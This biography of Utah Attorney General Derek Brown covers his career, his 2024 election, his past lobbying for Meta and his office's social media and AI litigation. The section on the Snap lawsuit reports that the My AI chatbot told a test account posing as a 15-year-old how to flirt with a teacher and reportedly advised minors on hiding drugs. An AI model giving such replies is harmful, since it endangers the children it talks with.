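# Derek Brown, Attorney General of Utah: career, 2024 election and the office's turn to child online safety and AI

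## Legal training, the legislature, Senate staff and the party chair, 1996 to 2021

Derek Brown (born 1971) is an American lawyer and Republican politician who has been Attorney General of Utah since January 2025. Before that, he served in the state House of Representatives, worked for three US senators, chaired the Utah Republican Party and spent several years in government relations (lobbying). Under him, the office has made child online safety and artificial intelligence two of its priorities.

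Utah's attorney general is the state's chief legal officer. Voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor for a four-year term, whereas the president nominates the US attorney general. Brown is the 22nd to hold the state post since statehood in 1896, according to the Utah Attorney General's Office's *History of the Office*. The state constitution makes the attorney general the legal adviser to state officers. The Utah Code's *Attorney General* chapter also requires the attorney general, with a few exceptions, to prosecute or defend every case to which the state or one of its officers, boards or commissions is a party, and to take charge of the state's civil legal matters. The office acts as lawyer for nearly 60 agencies, boards, colleges and other bodies, according to its page *What We Do*. It also enforces some state laws in its own right.

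### Education and law practice

Much of the published detail on Brown's early career comes from official biographies or interviews with him. The fullest biography, on the website of the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), is useful mainly for its dates. It reads as a tribute, saying that Brown "flourished" at one law firm and "courageously stepped down" from the legislature.

Brown graduated from Brigham Young University (BYU) in 1996 with a degree in English and minors in business administration and music. He deferred his place at law school for a year to travel in Europe with his wife, Emilie. After they returned, he interned for two Democrats. Brown told the Deseret News for a profile during the 2024 campaign that he met Scott Howell, a Democratic leader in the state senate, at church, and Howell offered him an internship for the legislative session. Brown replied that he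 was not sure he was a Democrat, but Howell did not mind. The connection helped Brown get a second internship, in the office he now runs, with Jan Graham, the Democrat who was attorney general from 1993 to 2001.

He chose Pepperdine University for law school because Emilie Brown's career was taking her to Los Angeles. There he edited the *Pepperdine Law Review* as editor-in-chief and graduated in 2000. The next two years hold a clerkship with Ruggero Aldisert, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, and a spell at the law firm Mayer Brown, and the sources disagree about which came first. In the NAAG biography the clerkship precedes the firm. The dated job list in BallotReady's *Derek Brown*, a voter-information profile, has Mayer Brown in 2000–01 and the judge in 2001–02. Either order fills the gap, and neither version comes from the court or the firm, so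 the point stays open. (BallotReady's list also has a University of Utah doctorate, dated 2018, that the official biographies leave out.)

The record is firmer from 2002, when Mike Lee, then a lawyer and later a US senator, recruited Brown to Sidley Austin in Washington to practise constitutional and appellate law. Lee himself gave that date in 2013. Brown left in 2004 to become counsel to Senator Bob Bennett of Utah. In 2006 he moved to the staff of Utah's other senator, Orrin Hatch, and stayed until 2007. The family had by then returned to Utah, again for Emilie Brown's work, this time in public television. It is hard to establish what Brown did for the two senators. The NAAG biography says only that he contributed "his expertise to the nation's governance".

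In the years before his first election, Brown was president and general counsel of Two Little Hands Entertainment (2007–11) and worked at the law firm Stucki Steele Pia Anderson (2008–10), according to BallotReady. He also taught communications law at BYU as an adjunct professor.

### The Utah House

Brown won House District 49, in the southern suburbs of Salt Lake City, in November 2010 by beating the Democratic incumbent, Jay Seegmiller. He received 5,875 votes to Seegmiller's 4,477, or 56.7%, according to Salt Lake County's *Final Official Election Results* (2010). A lower figure, 55.87%, also circulates, but it matches the early count in the Deseret News' *Unofficial 2010 general election results* (2010), which the county's final return supersedes. In the same early count, Seegmiller was one of five Democratic incumbents to lose seats in the Utah House. Brown held the district in 2012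 with 11,365 votes to Mark Quigley's 7,191, or 61.2%, according to Salt Lake County's *Official Election Results* (2012).

Sources differ on which committees Brown served on. Stateside, a government affairs firm, lists Judiciary, Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice, and Rules, where he was vice chair. BYU's student newspaper, The Daily Universe, lists Business and Labor instead of Judiciary and adds that he chaired a committee reviewing occupational licences. Legislators change committees between sessions, so both lists may be right.

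In the 2013 session Brown introduced 13 bills, tying two colleagues for fifth place in the House, according to Utah Data Points (2013), a blog on the state's politics. One of them, HB 46, proposed dropping the hours of practice that Utah required of anyone seeking a licence as a hearing instrument specialist. The Utah Taxpayers Association (2013), reviewing bills before the session, thought the state would do better to abolish the licence altogether.

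Another of the 13, HB 295, dealt with electronic proof of "owner's or operator's security", the statutory phrase for motor insurance. According to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors*, Brown was the primary sponsor, Senator Todd Weiler carried the bill jointly, and the governor signed it into law on 26 March 2013. Its connection to technology is modest, and neither bill concerns privacy or children. Two bills from a single session are too few to show whether he took up those subjects elsewhere. His campaign's *Meet Derek* lists his causes in the House as lower taxes, support for law enforcement, lighter regulation and resistance to the federal government.

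### Lee's office and the private sector

In December 2013 Lee announced that Brown would become his deputy chief of staff and Utah state director. Brown resigned his seat effective 2 January 2014, about a year before his second term ended, and started the new job the next day. Lee's chief of staff, Boyd Matheson, had been covering the state director's duties for a year. In the announcement, *Lee Names Derek Brown as Deputy Chief of Staff/State Director*, Matheson described the job as helping to carry out the office's strategy and "connecting it to the people of Utah". Brown expected to work with community, government and business leaders around the state.

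Brown left partly out of personal loyalty to Lee, whom he had known for over a decade, and partly because of a complaint about federal power. "We are boxed in as a state," he told The Daily Universe. He thought Utah was governing itself well but had no say. A Senate office was a way to act on that from the federal side. The newspaper also reported that he had left Utah for Washington, which is hard to reconcile with the post itself and with its own report that he was teaching in Salt Lake City that semester.

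How long Brown worked for Lee is less clear. NAAG's biography says "two years", while BallotReady lists 2013 to 2016. Lee's announcement gives January 2014 as the start, so the 2013 date probably reflects the appointment. The end date is given only as 2016, so he could have stayed anywhere from two years to almost three. The shorter biography now on the attorney general's website, *Attorney General Derek Brown*, names Bennett and Hatch but omits Lee.

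The shorter biography also omits Brown's private-sector jobs, and the longer NAAG version refers to them only as "private sector". According to BallotReady, he was vice president for legislative affairs and strategy at 1-800 Contacts, a contact-lens retailer, in 2016–17, and managing partner of Utah Policy Advocates, a government relations firm, from 2017 to 2021. He therefore ran a lobbying business throughout his term as party chair, some time before Meta became his best-known client.

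### Chairing the Utah Republican Party

When Brown took over the party in May 2019, it had spent five years fighting SB54, a 2014 state law that lets candidates reach the primary ballot by collecting voters' signatures instead of winning over party delegates at a convention. The party sued to protect the convention route and lost at every level, and some large donors who liked the law stopped giving. Brown ran with the backing of Lee, Senator Mitt Romney and Governor Gary Herbert. On 4 May he won 62% of the delegates' votes against 32% for Phill Wright, a more conservative former vice-chair, according to KUER, a Salt Lake City public radio station.

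Timing also helped the party's finances. The US Supreme Court had refused the party's last appeal a few months earlier, which removed the donors' main grievance. Once the case was over, the software executive Dave Bateman forgave the party's largest bill, more than $200,000 in legal fees that he had taken on. Brown put the remaining, ordinary debts at about $100,000 in his first week. The Deseret News (2019) reported that the headquarters phones were still cut off for non-payment at the time. By June his figure was $137,746.35. He said that creditors he had never heard of had sent in invoices after his election, which may account for the rise.

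Public filings show the party's shortage of cash more clearly than its debt. In *Newly elected Utah Republican chairman says the party is now out of debt* (2019), The Salt Lake Tribune compared Brown's figure for the debt with those filings. The party's state disclosures showed a balance of $181 at the end of 2018, while its federal report for the end of May 2019 showed $46,709 in hand and only $4,000 owed. Brown's predecessor, Rob Anderson, had complained of the debts for years, so nobody doubts that they existed, but the exact sum comes from Brown.

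Brown announced in June that the party had paid off all its debts. The last cheque, for $26,000, went to the Washington County Republicans, whose money the state party had held and spent. Three donors gave two thirds of the $135,000 total, according to the names Brown gave UtahPolicy.com for *Here's how the Utah GOP was able to pay off $135,000*. Mike Schultz, then majority whip in the Utah House, and Brad Bonham, a former House candidate, each gave $40,000, and the banker A. Scott Anderson gave $10,000. Several supporters had told Brown during the race that they would be interested in helping if he won, so his election seems to have prompted the donations. He declined a separate offer from Bateman to clear the operating debt in return for certain guarantees.

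Brown later wrote that the party raised over $1 million during his term. ProPublica's *Utah Republican Party PRE-GENERAL Filings* lists $2,889.79 in the party's federal account in mid-October 2018 and $281,785.27 two years later. The increase is consistent with his claim, but one account cannot confirm the total. By October 2022, under his successor, the balance had fallen to $408.07.

Brown told Wood (2019), in *The new Utah Republican chairman talks about party unity, Democratic 'socialism'*, that a party chair should stay out of policy, and he declined to discuss abortion or a constitutional convention for that reason. He saw his job as getting candidates elected and left the choice of candidates to delegates and voters. He also wanted shorter conventions because he thought 12-hour meetings made it harder to recruit delegates.

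Because of the pandemic, the Utah Republican Party, then chaired by Brown, held its 2020 nominating convention online on 25 April, with early voting from 23 April. Candidates recorded their speeches in advance, and delegates voted through a phone app called Voatz, or by calling in if the app failed (KUER, *Utah Republican Party State Convention Results Roll In*, 2020). *Utah Convention Results* (2020), by the election analyst Jim Ellis, reports turnout of about 93% of 3,850 eligible delegates, compared with 85% at the Democrats' online convention the same day.

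Brown praised the convention in a message to members, *Utah State GOP Nominating Convention Report* (2020). He wrote that more delegates had voted than in 2018 or 2019, that the event had made money, and that 90% of those surveyed were satisfied. In the survey, 13% wanted to go back to meeting in person. The party ran the survey itself, and it covered almost 1,000 people, a little over a quarter of those who voted, so the turnout figure is stronger evidence that the format worked.

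In the 4th Congressional District, those delegates preferred Kim Coleman, a state legislator, to Burgess Owens, a former football player, by 54.5% to 45.5%. Owens beat Coleman in the June primary, and in November he unseated Ben McAdams, Utah's only Democrat in Congress, by 179,688 votes to 175,923, a margin of one percentage point (GameTimePA, *2020 Utah U.S. House*, 2020). McAdams had won the seat by 694 votes two years earlier. Brown later counted Owens's victory among his achievements.

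Brown told Lisa Riley Roche (2020), in *Burgess Owens wins back Utah's 4th Congressional District seat for Republicans*, that winning back the 4th District seat was his "No. 1 goal", and his farewell letter lists helping Owens among the successes of his term. The returns establish that Owens won, but not how much the party contributed, and many other factors may have helped him. McAdams blamed high turnout in a district that leans Republican, and recalled that ballot measures such as medical marijuana had brought out extra Democrats in 2018. Chris Karpowitz, a political scientist at BYU, saw a national pattern of Republicans below the presidential race beating expectations. Donald Trump had endorsed Owens, and national figures raised money for the campaign. Candidates and outside groups spent more than $22 million on the contest, and the state party's entire October federal balance would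 have covered about one-eightieth of that. Brown's party was solvent and staffed, which it had not been when Mia Love lost the seat in 2018, and that could have mattered in a race this close, but nobody has shown that it did.

In March 2021 Brown announced that he would not seek a second term. *Utah GOP chair says he won't seek another term* (Williams, 2021) quotes his letter, which said his family needed "a dad with one full-time job — not two". His other job was lobbying at Utah Policy Advocates. Lobbyists deal with legislators daily, and most Utah legislators belonged to the party he chaired. He gave up the chair at the party convention on 1 May and stayed in lobbying.

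## Lobbying for Meta, the 2024 election and taking office

### Lobbying for Meta

When Brown stepped down as party chair in 2021, his lobbying clients included Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. By 2023 he was working for Lincoln Hill Partners, a Salt Lake City lobbying firm. He also had clients in real estate, the arts, medical cannabis and alcohol, according to *Voter's guide to the GOP primary candidates for attorney general* (Leonard, 2024).

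Brown's lobbying for Meta became relevant to his political career because Utah was then writing some of the country's first laws on children's use of social media. On 23 March 2023 Governor Spencer Cox signed two of them, S.B. 152 and H.B. 311. *Utah Social Media Law May Set Tone For Child Safety Regs* (Magnani, Altman and Danieli, 2023) calls them "first-of-a-kind". S.B. 152 required large social media companies to verify the age of Utah users and to get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 could hold an account. H.B. 311 made the companies liable for harm that minors suffered on their platforms, as the law firm Hunton's *Utah Legislature Passes Bills Restricting Social Media Accounts for Minors* explains. The primary sponsor of H.B. 311 was Jordan Teuscher, a Republican from South Jordan (BillSponsor, *Utah House Bill 311*, 2023).

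Brown was Meta's lobbyist when these bills passed, so they are very probably the ones he worked on, but during the campaign neither he nor Teuscher named any bill when describing the talks. The legislature rewrote the law a year later. Teuscher presented that bill, H.B. 464, on 14 February 2024 (Utah House Judiciary Committee, 2024). Brown had stopped lobbying for Meta by then, though he could have joined earlier discussions of the rewrite.

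Teuscher told the Deseret News that social media companies hired Brown soon after lawmakers took up the issue. He said Brown never came in with an air of "let's try to shut this down or kill it", but asked how to balance the companies' business needs with protecting children. The companies grew more willing to compromise as Brown became more involved, Teuscher said. Teuscher was not a neutral source, since he endorsed Brown soon after Brown entered the race and gave this account for a campaign profile. But he had been on the other side of the negotiation, and would have had little reason to praise Brown if Brown had tried to wreck his bill.

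Brown claimed a larger role. He said after a debate that he had worked with lawmakers, constitutional experts and Cox's office to help "create a series of bills" to support parents whose children use social media, the Deseret News (2024) reported. Both men describe Brown as a mediator. But companies pay lobbyists to get something, and neither man identified a clause that Meta asked for, won or gave up. Their accounts therefore don't show whether Brown made the laws stronger, weaker or just easier for Meta to accept.

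Sources differ on when Brown stopped lobbying. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Derek Brown's lobbying for Meta and campaign fundraising* (2024), his disclosure report shows six years of work for Facebook, and he dropped the company in December 2023, a few weeks after announcing his candidacy. According to Leonard's guide, he lobbied until the beginning of 2024. Both may be right, since Leonard was describing all of Brown's clients and the Tribune described only Facebook.

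Even going by the December date, Brown represented Meta for at least a month after Utah sued the company in October 2023. During the last few weeks of that work, he was also testing support for a run for attorney general, whose office was handling the case.

### The conflict-of-interest objection

Two of Brown's rivals criticized his lobbying for Meta. Rachel Terry, director of the state's Division of Risk Management, opposed him in the Republican primary and brought it up five minutes into their debate on 11 June 2024, according to The Daily Utah Chronicle (2024). "When he was representing Facebook, he wasn't representing the children of Utah," she said.

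Brown answered that he no longer represented the company, "so there is no conflict". Terry told reporters afterwards that every lawyer knew conflicts outlast the client relationship. She had the stronger argument, and Brown in effect conceded this through the arrangements he later made for Meta cases. He also pointed out that Cox and the legislators who had targeted social media companies were backing him. Their support is good evidence that they trusted him, but it does not settle what a lawyer owes to a former client.

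Michelle Quist, a litigator running for the small United Utah Party, went further in the general election debate on 1 October. She said that a lawyer cannot sue a former client, according to Dunphey's *Utah candidates for attorney general vow to restore transparency and trust* (2024). Her claim was too broad, because professional rules generally stop a lawyer from opposing a former client only in the same or a closely related matter. But talks about children's accounts and a lawsuit about harm to children involve similar subjects. Brown replied that the office had almost 300 attorneys and routinely dealt with former clients. He later told reporters that he would set up a firewall and leave the matter to others where necessary, according to Fox 13's *Utah attorney general candidates spar on ethics, social media and public lands*.

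Brown also defended the work by saying it qualified him for the job. "Out of 8,000 lawyers in the state, Meta hired me," he said in June, and he repeated the argument after he won. Quist replied that he "shouldn't trump up his experience" if he could not use it. She had a point about the Meta case, since a lawyer who steps aside from it cannot use his knowledge of the company there. He could still apply what he had learned to suits against other companies, or use it to advise legislators on new bills.

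### The exploratory committee and Reyes's withdrawal

Brown announced an exploratory committee, a group that tests support for a candidacy, on 16 November 2023. Sean Reyes, the Republican incumbent, had not yet said whether he would run again. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Embattled A.G. Sean Reyes may have his first challenger for Utah's 2024 election* (2023) noted that the committee's chair, former governor Gary Herbert, had appointed Reyes in 2013.

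Reyes was in difficulty over his long friendship with Tim Ballard, founder of the anti-trafficking group Operation Underground Railroad, whom several women had accused of misconduct. Legislators had ordered an audit of the attorney general's office. The Tribune had also found that Reyes used campaign donations for more than 30 trips in three years, some to luxury resorts. In early December he announced he would not seek re-election and said he believed Ballard's accusers.

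The two attorneys general before Reyes had also faced accusations of misconduct. Prosecutors charged Mark Shurtleff, who served from 2001 to 2013, with bribery and accepting gifts, but later dropped the charges. John Swallow resigned in 2013, his first year in office. He was accused of extorting money and favours from a businessman who had a plea deal with the office, and was acquitted at trial. None of the three has been convicted, but together they had held the post for more than two decades, and every candidate in 2024 promised to restore trust in it.

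Brown declared his candidacy on 12 December 2023, days after Reyes withdrew. *Derek Brown says decision to run for Utah AG wasn't related to Reyes' announcement* (KSL NewsRadio, 2023) quotes him as saying that whether the incumbent ran "was never a function" of his own decision. He had formed his committee in November, when Reyes could still have been his opponent, which supports his account.

### Convention, primary and general election

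At the party's convention on 27 April 2024, Brown came third of four in the first round of delegate voting, with 16.7%, and was eliminated. The delegates had chosen him as party chair five years earlier. Frank Mylar, a lawyer in private practice who had once worked in the attorney general's office, beat Terry in the second round by 59.8% to 40.2%, and both advanced to the primary.

Brown joined them there because he had also collected signatures. SB54, the law his party had fought in court until shortly before he became chair, thus saved his candidacy. (Mylar thought that law might be unconstitutional and said he would have a duty not to defend it if he reached that conclusion.)

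Brown had large advantages among ordinary Republican voters. By the end of May he had raised $509,068.68, more than three times as much as Terry and Mylar combined, according to Leonard's guide. An outside group, Building America's Future, announced a six-figure ad purchase on his behalf, according to *A nonprofit spent 6 figures on ads for Republican attorney general candidate Derek Brown*. Cox, Senator Mike Lee, state senate president Stuart Adams and House speaker Mike Schultz endorsed him. Schultz was one of the donors who had cleared the party's debts in 2019.

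Terry used this support against him, arguing that the governor and legislators had asked Brown to run, paid for his campaign and campaigned for him, which was "as close to being an appointed attorney general, as I can imagine". Mylar objected to the size of some donations, including $50,000 from Wasatch Group, a property management company. Brown said that a broad base of support left him less beholden to any one donor, and that his endorsers often disagreed with each other. His answer addressed the number of his backers better than it addressed Terry's point that an attorney general must sometimes tell a governor or a legislature that it is wrong.

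Brown won the Republican primary on 25 June with 178,164 votes (43.6%), ahead of Terry (32.6%) and Mylar (23.9%). He did not need a majority because the nomination requires only a plurality.

The general election had a single debate, at Southern Utah University on 1 October. Brown, a former Meta lobbyist, was the most committed to the suits against Meta and other social media companies, and said he would keep them moving. Rudy Bautista, the Democrat, said he would look at each one but was "inclined to not" continue, according to the Deseret News (2024). Andrew McCullough, the Libertarian, wanted to leave the matter to parents, and Quist said the state had not worked out how to protect children without infringing free speech.

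By the end of September, Brown had raised over $990,000 that year, compared with about $132,000 for Quist and $100 for Bautista, who refused donations, according to *Transparency, trust issues dominate Utah attorney general debate* (Leonard, 2024). The debate commission's September poll put Brown at 43.6%, which he called "wildly out of whack" with his own polling.

On 5 November, Brown won with 838,445 votes, or 57.84%, to 27.68% for Bautista and 7.16% for Quist. McCullough and Austin Hepworth, an unaffiliated candidate, shared the rest. Brown carried all but two of Utah's 29 counties, although he led by only two points in Salt Lake County, the largest. His share was 2.7 points below Reyes's in 2020. Because Utah is so heavily Republican, the 30-point victory is little evidence of what voters thought about his lobbying for Meta, and the fall from 2020 could be due as much to the larger number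 of candidates as to the lobbying.

### What he promised

In written answers for The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah A.G. Sean Reyes is leaving office* (2024), Brown listed three objectives: to defend Utah's rights and uphold the law, especially for children and crime victims; to resist federal overreach, including over public lands; and to strengthen the office with better management and more resources. On accountability, he told the Deseret News (2024) in April that he would act on the legislative audit, publish his calendar and set up a constituent service like the one he had managed for Lee.

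Brown criticized technology companies for harm to children and for what he called their "collusion with big government" to censor conservatives. Stateside (2024) lists the second issue among his pledges, along with an inquiry into whether drug companies and the federal government had restricted information about COVID-19. The front page of his campaign site summarized these positions as a promise to stand up to "Big Tech, Big Pharma, and Big Government".

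In his June answers, Brown said he would continue the Meta suit "unless these companies are willing to take proactive steps" to limit the damage to children. By October he was promising to continue it without mentioning any such condition.

None of these promises concerned artificial intelligence. When the Deseret News asked the candidates in April about social media litigation, only Quist mentioned AI, as one of several issues that Utah's social media law raised. Nothing in the campaign suggests that Brown thought his office would need to police AI.

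### Transition and first days in office

After the election Brown assembled a transition team of more than 40 volunteers for what he called a top-to-bottom review. According to *Derek Brown announces team to review Utah Attorney General's Office* (Seariac, 2024), the team's chairs were John Dougall, the departing state auditor; Tyler Green, a former Utah solicitor general; and Greg Skordas, the Democrat who had lost to Reyes in 2020. Scott Howell, who had given Brown his first political internship, was also a member. Lowry Snow, a former legislator and state bar president, led a group on ethics.

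During this review, Brown told Leonard (2025), in *Attorney General-elect Derek Brown plans to modernize the office using AI*, that he wanted AI to help his lawyers keep pace with the large international firms arriving in Utah. He said that lawyers had worried a few years earlier that using AI might be malpractice, and that they now wondered whether failing to use it might be.

Brown took office on 6 January 2025. He took the oath at the public inauguration on 8 January, at the Eccles Theater in Salt Lake City, and some reports treat that date as the start of his term.

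Just before taking office, Brown told the Deseret News that his first priority was protecting Utahns, particularly children, followed by resisting federal overreach and then improving how the office was run. He wanted to "ratchet up" the social media lawsuits. He had listed nearly the same priorities in June, so child safety was already at the top when he took office.

He also announced several measures against conflicts of interest. His family put its assets in a blind trust, which keeps the owners from knowing what it holds. He promised to leave nonprofit boards, find a way to refuse political donations from anyone involved with the office, and create a permanent ethics committee. At his first press conference, on 9 January, he said he had set up a "conflict wall" for Meta and would defer to other attorneys on anything involving the company, according to Dunphey (2025), in *Utah's next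 attorney general wants to make the office more transparent*.

Reports of that press conference differ on how far Brown committed to Reyes's lawsuits. Pitts (2025), in *Derek Brown outlines his priorities as Utah's new attorney general*, wrote that Brown planned to continue all of them, though his position could change. Dunphey wrote that Brown could not yet say whether the state would abandon any. He did commit firmly to continuing the social media cases and Utah's claim to 18.5 million acres of federal land. He kept his word on the social media cases, since the office's page on *Social media litigation* still lists suits against Meta and TikTok, and a third against Snap.

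Reyes fought to keep his calendars secret and released them only in late 2024, after settling a lawsuit with the broadcaster KSL, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Brown promises transparency as he becomes Utah's new attorney general* (2025). Under Brown, the Utah Attorney General's Office publishes a schedule of his past week. Some entries are specific, such as one from May 2026 that records meetings with the US Department of Justice and with Lee. Others give only "case briefing" or "legislative meeting", and the entry for 18 November 2025 is "No public meetings". This is much more than Reyes offered voluntarily, but less than the "full calendar" that Pitts reported Brown had promised.

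The financial measures are harder to verify. Brown confirmed the blind trust and his departure from the boards in KSL NewsRadio's *Meet newly inaugurated Utah Attorney General Derek Brown* (2025), but this is his own statement rather than a filing.

Brown had promised to keep his distance from anything involving Meta and said he would leave the decisions to his colleagues. According to the schedule published by the Utah Attorney General's Office, he attended a hearing in the state's case against Meta on 27 July 2026 at the Matheson Courthouse in Salt Lake City. The entry does not give his role, and he may have left every decision to his colleagues, but his attendance raises a question about the conflict wall.

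## How child online safety and AI became priorities of the office

### The cases Brown inherited

When Brown took office, Utah was already suing two social media companies. It had sued TikTok on 10 October 2023, Meta two weeks later and TikTok again on 3 June 2024, according to the litigation timeline of the Utah Attorney General's Office. In the first TikTok suit, the state alleged that the company misrepresented the app's safety while its algorithms encouraged addictive use by children. In the second, it alleged that people used the app's virtual currency to pay for the sexual exploitation of children on TikTok LIVE, the app's live-streaming feature.

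The Division of Consumer Protection, part of Utah's Department of Commerce, is the plaintiff in all three suits, and the attorney general's office represents it. The suits rely on the Utah Consumer Sales Practices Act, a general law against deceptive practices and "unconscionable" ones, meaning those so unfair to consumers that a court may forbid or penalize them. Utah sued Meta in Utah state court, while 33 states sued the company together in federal court in California (TechBuzz News, 2026).

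Brown also took over the defence of the Minor Protection in Social Media Act, the 2024 law that replaced the one he had probably lobbied on for Meta. It required social media companies to identify minors with at least 95% accuracy and to give them the most private settings unless a parent agreed to change them. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, sued, and in September 2024 a federal judge, Robert Shelby, blocked the law (Hanson, 2024, *Utah social media law aimed at protecting children is blocked*). Shelby found that it probably violated the First Amendment's free speech protections, and the state appealed.

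The appeal, now called NetChoice v. Brown, depends largely on how the law defines a social media company. If the definition depends on what people post, a court will normally apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. The test requires a state to show, among other things, a compelling interest. Brown's appeal brief claimed one in children's mental health and privacy, according to MediaPost's *Utah Asks Court To Reinstate Social Media Restrictions*. His office also argued that the test should not apply. On 20 November 2025, judges on the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit questioned the office's lawyer, Erin Middleton, closely about the definition, according to Bloomberg Law's *Utah Social Media Law Appeals Panel Ponders ‘Covered Websites’* (2025). The Utah Attorney General's Office (2025) wrote to the court on 30 December that the law leaves out only email, cloud storage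 and document-sharing services, and that these differ from social media in how they work, not in their content. The court does not appear to have ruled since.

### The suit against Snap

Brown's office filed its first new child-safety lawsuit on 30 June 2025, against Snap, the owner of Snapchat. The case brought AI into the state's child-safety litigation because it covers My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to the app in 2023. My AI sits at the top of each user's list of chats, and the state says users cannot remove it.

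The Division was asking about My AI, Snap's chatbot, before Brown took office. In 2023 it subpoenaed Snap for documents on several features, including My AI, according to Snap's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which began a separate federal case. Snap started handing over documents in February 2024. Early in 2025 the attorney general's office sent Snap another subpoena under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law on collecting data from children under 13.

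On 22 May 2025, after a referral from the Division, Deputy Attorney General Douglas Crapo gave Snap formal notice that it was violating the Utah Consumer Privacy Act. His letter was almost entirely about My AI. He wrote that Snap passed users' conversations with the chatbot to OpenAI, which stored them for up to 30 days, and that Snap's privacy policy did not name OpenAI. The chatbot also received users' locations even when they had switched on "Ghost Mode", which is supposed to limit location sharing. It kept asking for more information from users who had told it they were under 13. To block its replies, parents had to open their own account, befriend their child in the app and then link the two accounts.

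The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025) lists the state's three counts against Snap. The state alleges that Snap engaged in an unconscionable practice by designing addictive features to exploit children, and that it deceived users and parents about the app's safety. It also alleges that Snap broke the Privacy Act by failing to tell people how it handled their data or let them opt out of sharing sensitive information. The department called the suit the first of its kind under that act.

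Much of the evidence about My AI became public a month later, when the state released a less redacted complaint. Senior engineering managers at Snap had called the chatbot's release "reckless" because of insufficient testing, according to States Newsroom's *Previously redacted details in Utah’s Snapchat lawsuit are now public* (2025). Employees warned that it "can be tricked into saying just about anything". The Division had also run test accounts with stated ages of 13 and 15. My AI told the 15-year-old account how to flirt with an adult teacher and suggested asking him to meet outside school. The state says the chatbot also told minors how to hide alcohol and drugs.

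No court has ruled on these allegations. The engineers' remarks are the more damaging evidence because they came from inside the company, although the state chose which ones to quote. The test accounts are weaker evidence. In one exchange the tester told the chatbot that they wanted to "push the boundaries", so the answers show what My AI would produce in response to such prompting, but not how often children received such advice. Snap replied that it had added safety and privacy protections to My AI since its launch.

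Much of the suit does not concern AI. Utah alleges, for instance, that Snap's safety team left more than 96% of the reports made about accounts unreviewed in 2021. Brown's statement in the announcement was about sexual predators and drug dealers and did not mention the chatbot.

### Snap's claim that Utah was evading a court order

Snap sued Brown and Katherine Hass, the Division's director, in federal court on 19 June 2025. Utah's privacy law requires the attorney general to give 30 days' notice before suing, and Snap filed with two days left. It wanted the court to stop the state from suing. Its lawyers argued that Utah was trying to use a consumer lawsuit to impose the same age checks that Shelby had blocked when the legislature required them by law. They quoted Brown's January promise to "ratchet up" social media litigation.

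This argument applies to only part of the state's case. A demand for stricter age checks resembles the blocked law, but a claim that Snap hid OpenAI's role does not, since adults have the same complaint.

Snap also relied on Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. In its summary of the dispute, Snap used that law to defend disappearing messages and its recommendation algorithm, but it defended My AI's answers under the First Amendment. It argued that choosing a chatbot's training data and engineering its behaviour are protected expression. Section 230 may not cover a chatbot's answers, because they are not obviously another person's posts. Snap acknowledged that the law in this area was "nascent".

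Judge Jill Parrish of the US District Court for the District of Utah denied Snap's request for an emergency order. In her *Memorandum Decision and Order Denying Ex Parte Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, she wrote that state courts also can and must enforce federal constitutional rights, and that the prospect of bad publicity was not enough to justify granting the request.

In a motion to dismiss, the State of Utah (2025) invoked the Younger doctrine, under which federal courts generally stay out of a state's enforcement case if the defendant can raise its federal defences in that case. The state argued that it had a strong interest in enforcing its consumer laws and that Snap would get a full and fair hearing in state court.

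Parrish agreed and dismissed the suit on 24 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026). She did so even though Snap had filed eleven days before Utah. She found that the state had not sued in bad faith and that no extraordinary circumstances called for federal intervention, according to the summary of her order in MLex's *US judge dismisses Snap lawsuit against Utah over child safety enforcement* (2026). Her decision settled which court should hear the dispute, and Snap can still argue in state court that Utah's claims are unconstitutional.

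### Where the lawsuits stand

Meta settled with Utah on 26 August 2026, less than three months before a trial was due in Salt Lake City (Winslow, 2026, *Meta settles social media lawsuit with Utah, other states*). Another 46 states and several territories joined the deal. Utah's share is $212 million over ten years. TechBuzz News puts the total at $12.2 billion, while Edelson (2026), a private law firm that represented Utah, puts it at "up to $17 billion". The words "up to" suggest that part of the money is conditional.

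Meta must also verify the ages of its young users and give parents easier controls, according to KSL's *What Meta settlement actually changes for Utah kids*. An independent auditor and the states will test whether the changes work. The settlement needed court approval when the parties announced it (Weaver, 2026, *Utah reaches $12B settlement with Meta over child safety practices*).

Brown had pledged to leave Meta matters to colleagues, but he spoke for the state that day. He said Meta must now put "kids' safety ahead of its business model" (Hill, 2026, *Meta to pay $12B to Utah, other states*). In its announcement, which appears in Iron County Today's *Sweeping Child-Safety Reforms on Instagram and Facebook with Independent Oversight*, the office credits Hass with leading the case and thanks Crapo and six assistant attorneys general for representing her division. The credits are consistent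 with the pledge, but they don't show who decided to settle.

The status of the other suits is less clear. The office's timeline lists no outcome for either TikTok case, but it also omits the Meta settlement, so it is not a reliable record. The Snap case has been free to proceed in state court in Salt Lake County since Parrish's ruling, apparently without a verdict or settlement so far.

### The AI Task Force

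On 13 November 2025 Brown and Jeff Jackson, the Democratic attorney general of North Carolina, announced a bipartisan AI Task Force. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task* (2025) names OpenAI and Microsoft as partners. The Attorney General Alliance, an association of attorneys general, helps run the task force.

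The task force aims to identify new AI problems with the help of police and outside experts, to develop basic safeguards against harm, especially to children, and to maintain a standing forum where attorneys general can follow developments and coordinate their responses. The Utah Attorney General's Office describes the safeguards as ones that developers "should follow", so they are voluntary, and the announcement committed neither company to adopting them. An attorney general could still cite them in a later consumer case as the standard a company should have met. The announcement set no deadline, and it is unclear what the task force has produced since.

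Working with these two companies put Brown's office in an awkward position. The state had alleged in its complaint against Snap that My AI users' private information went to OpenAI and to Microsoft's advertising business. Neither company is a defendant, but both could have to supply evidence. Because Brown's office enforces consumer law, it may also have to sue its partners one day.

Brown said he wanted the task force to stop abuses of AI "before they ever happen", whereas a lawsuit usually comes afterwards. Jackson added that Congress had not passed basic protections and the states could not wait. These are reasons for attorneys general to act early, but they do not explain why the companies should take part. The obvious practical reason is that developers know their own systems best.

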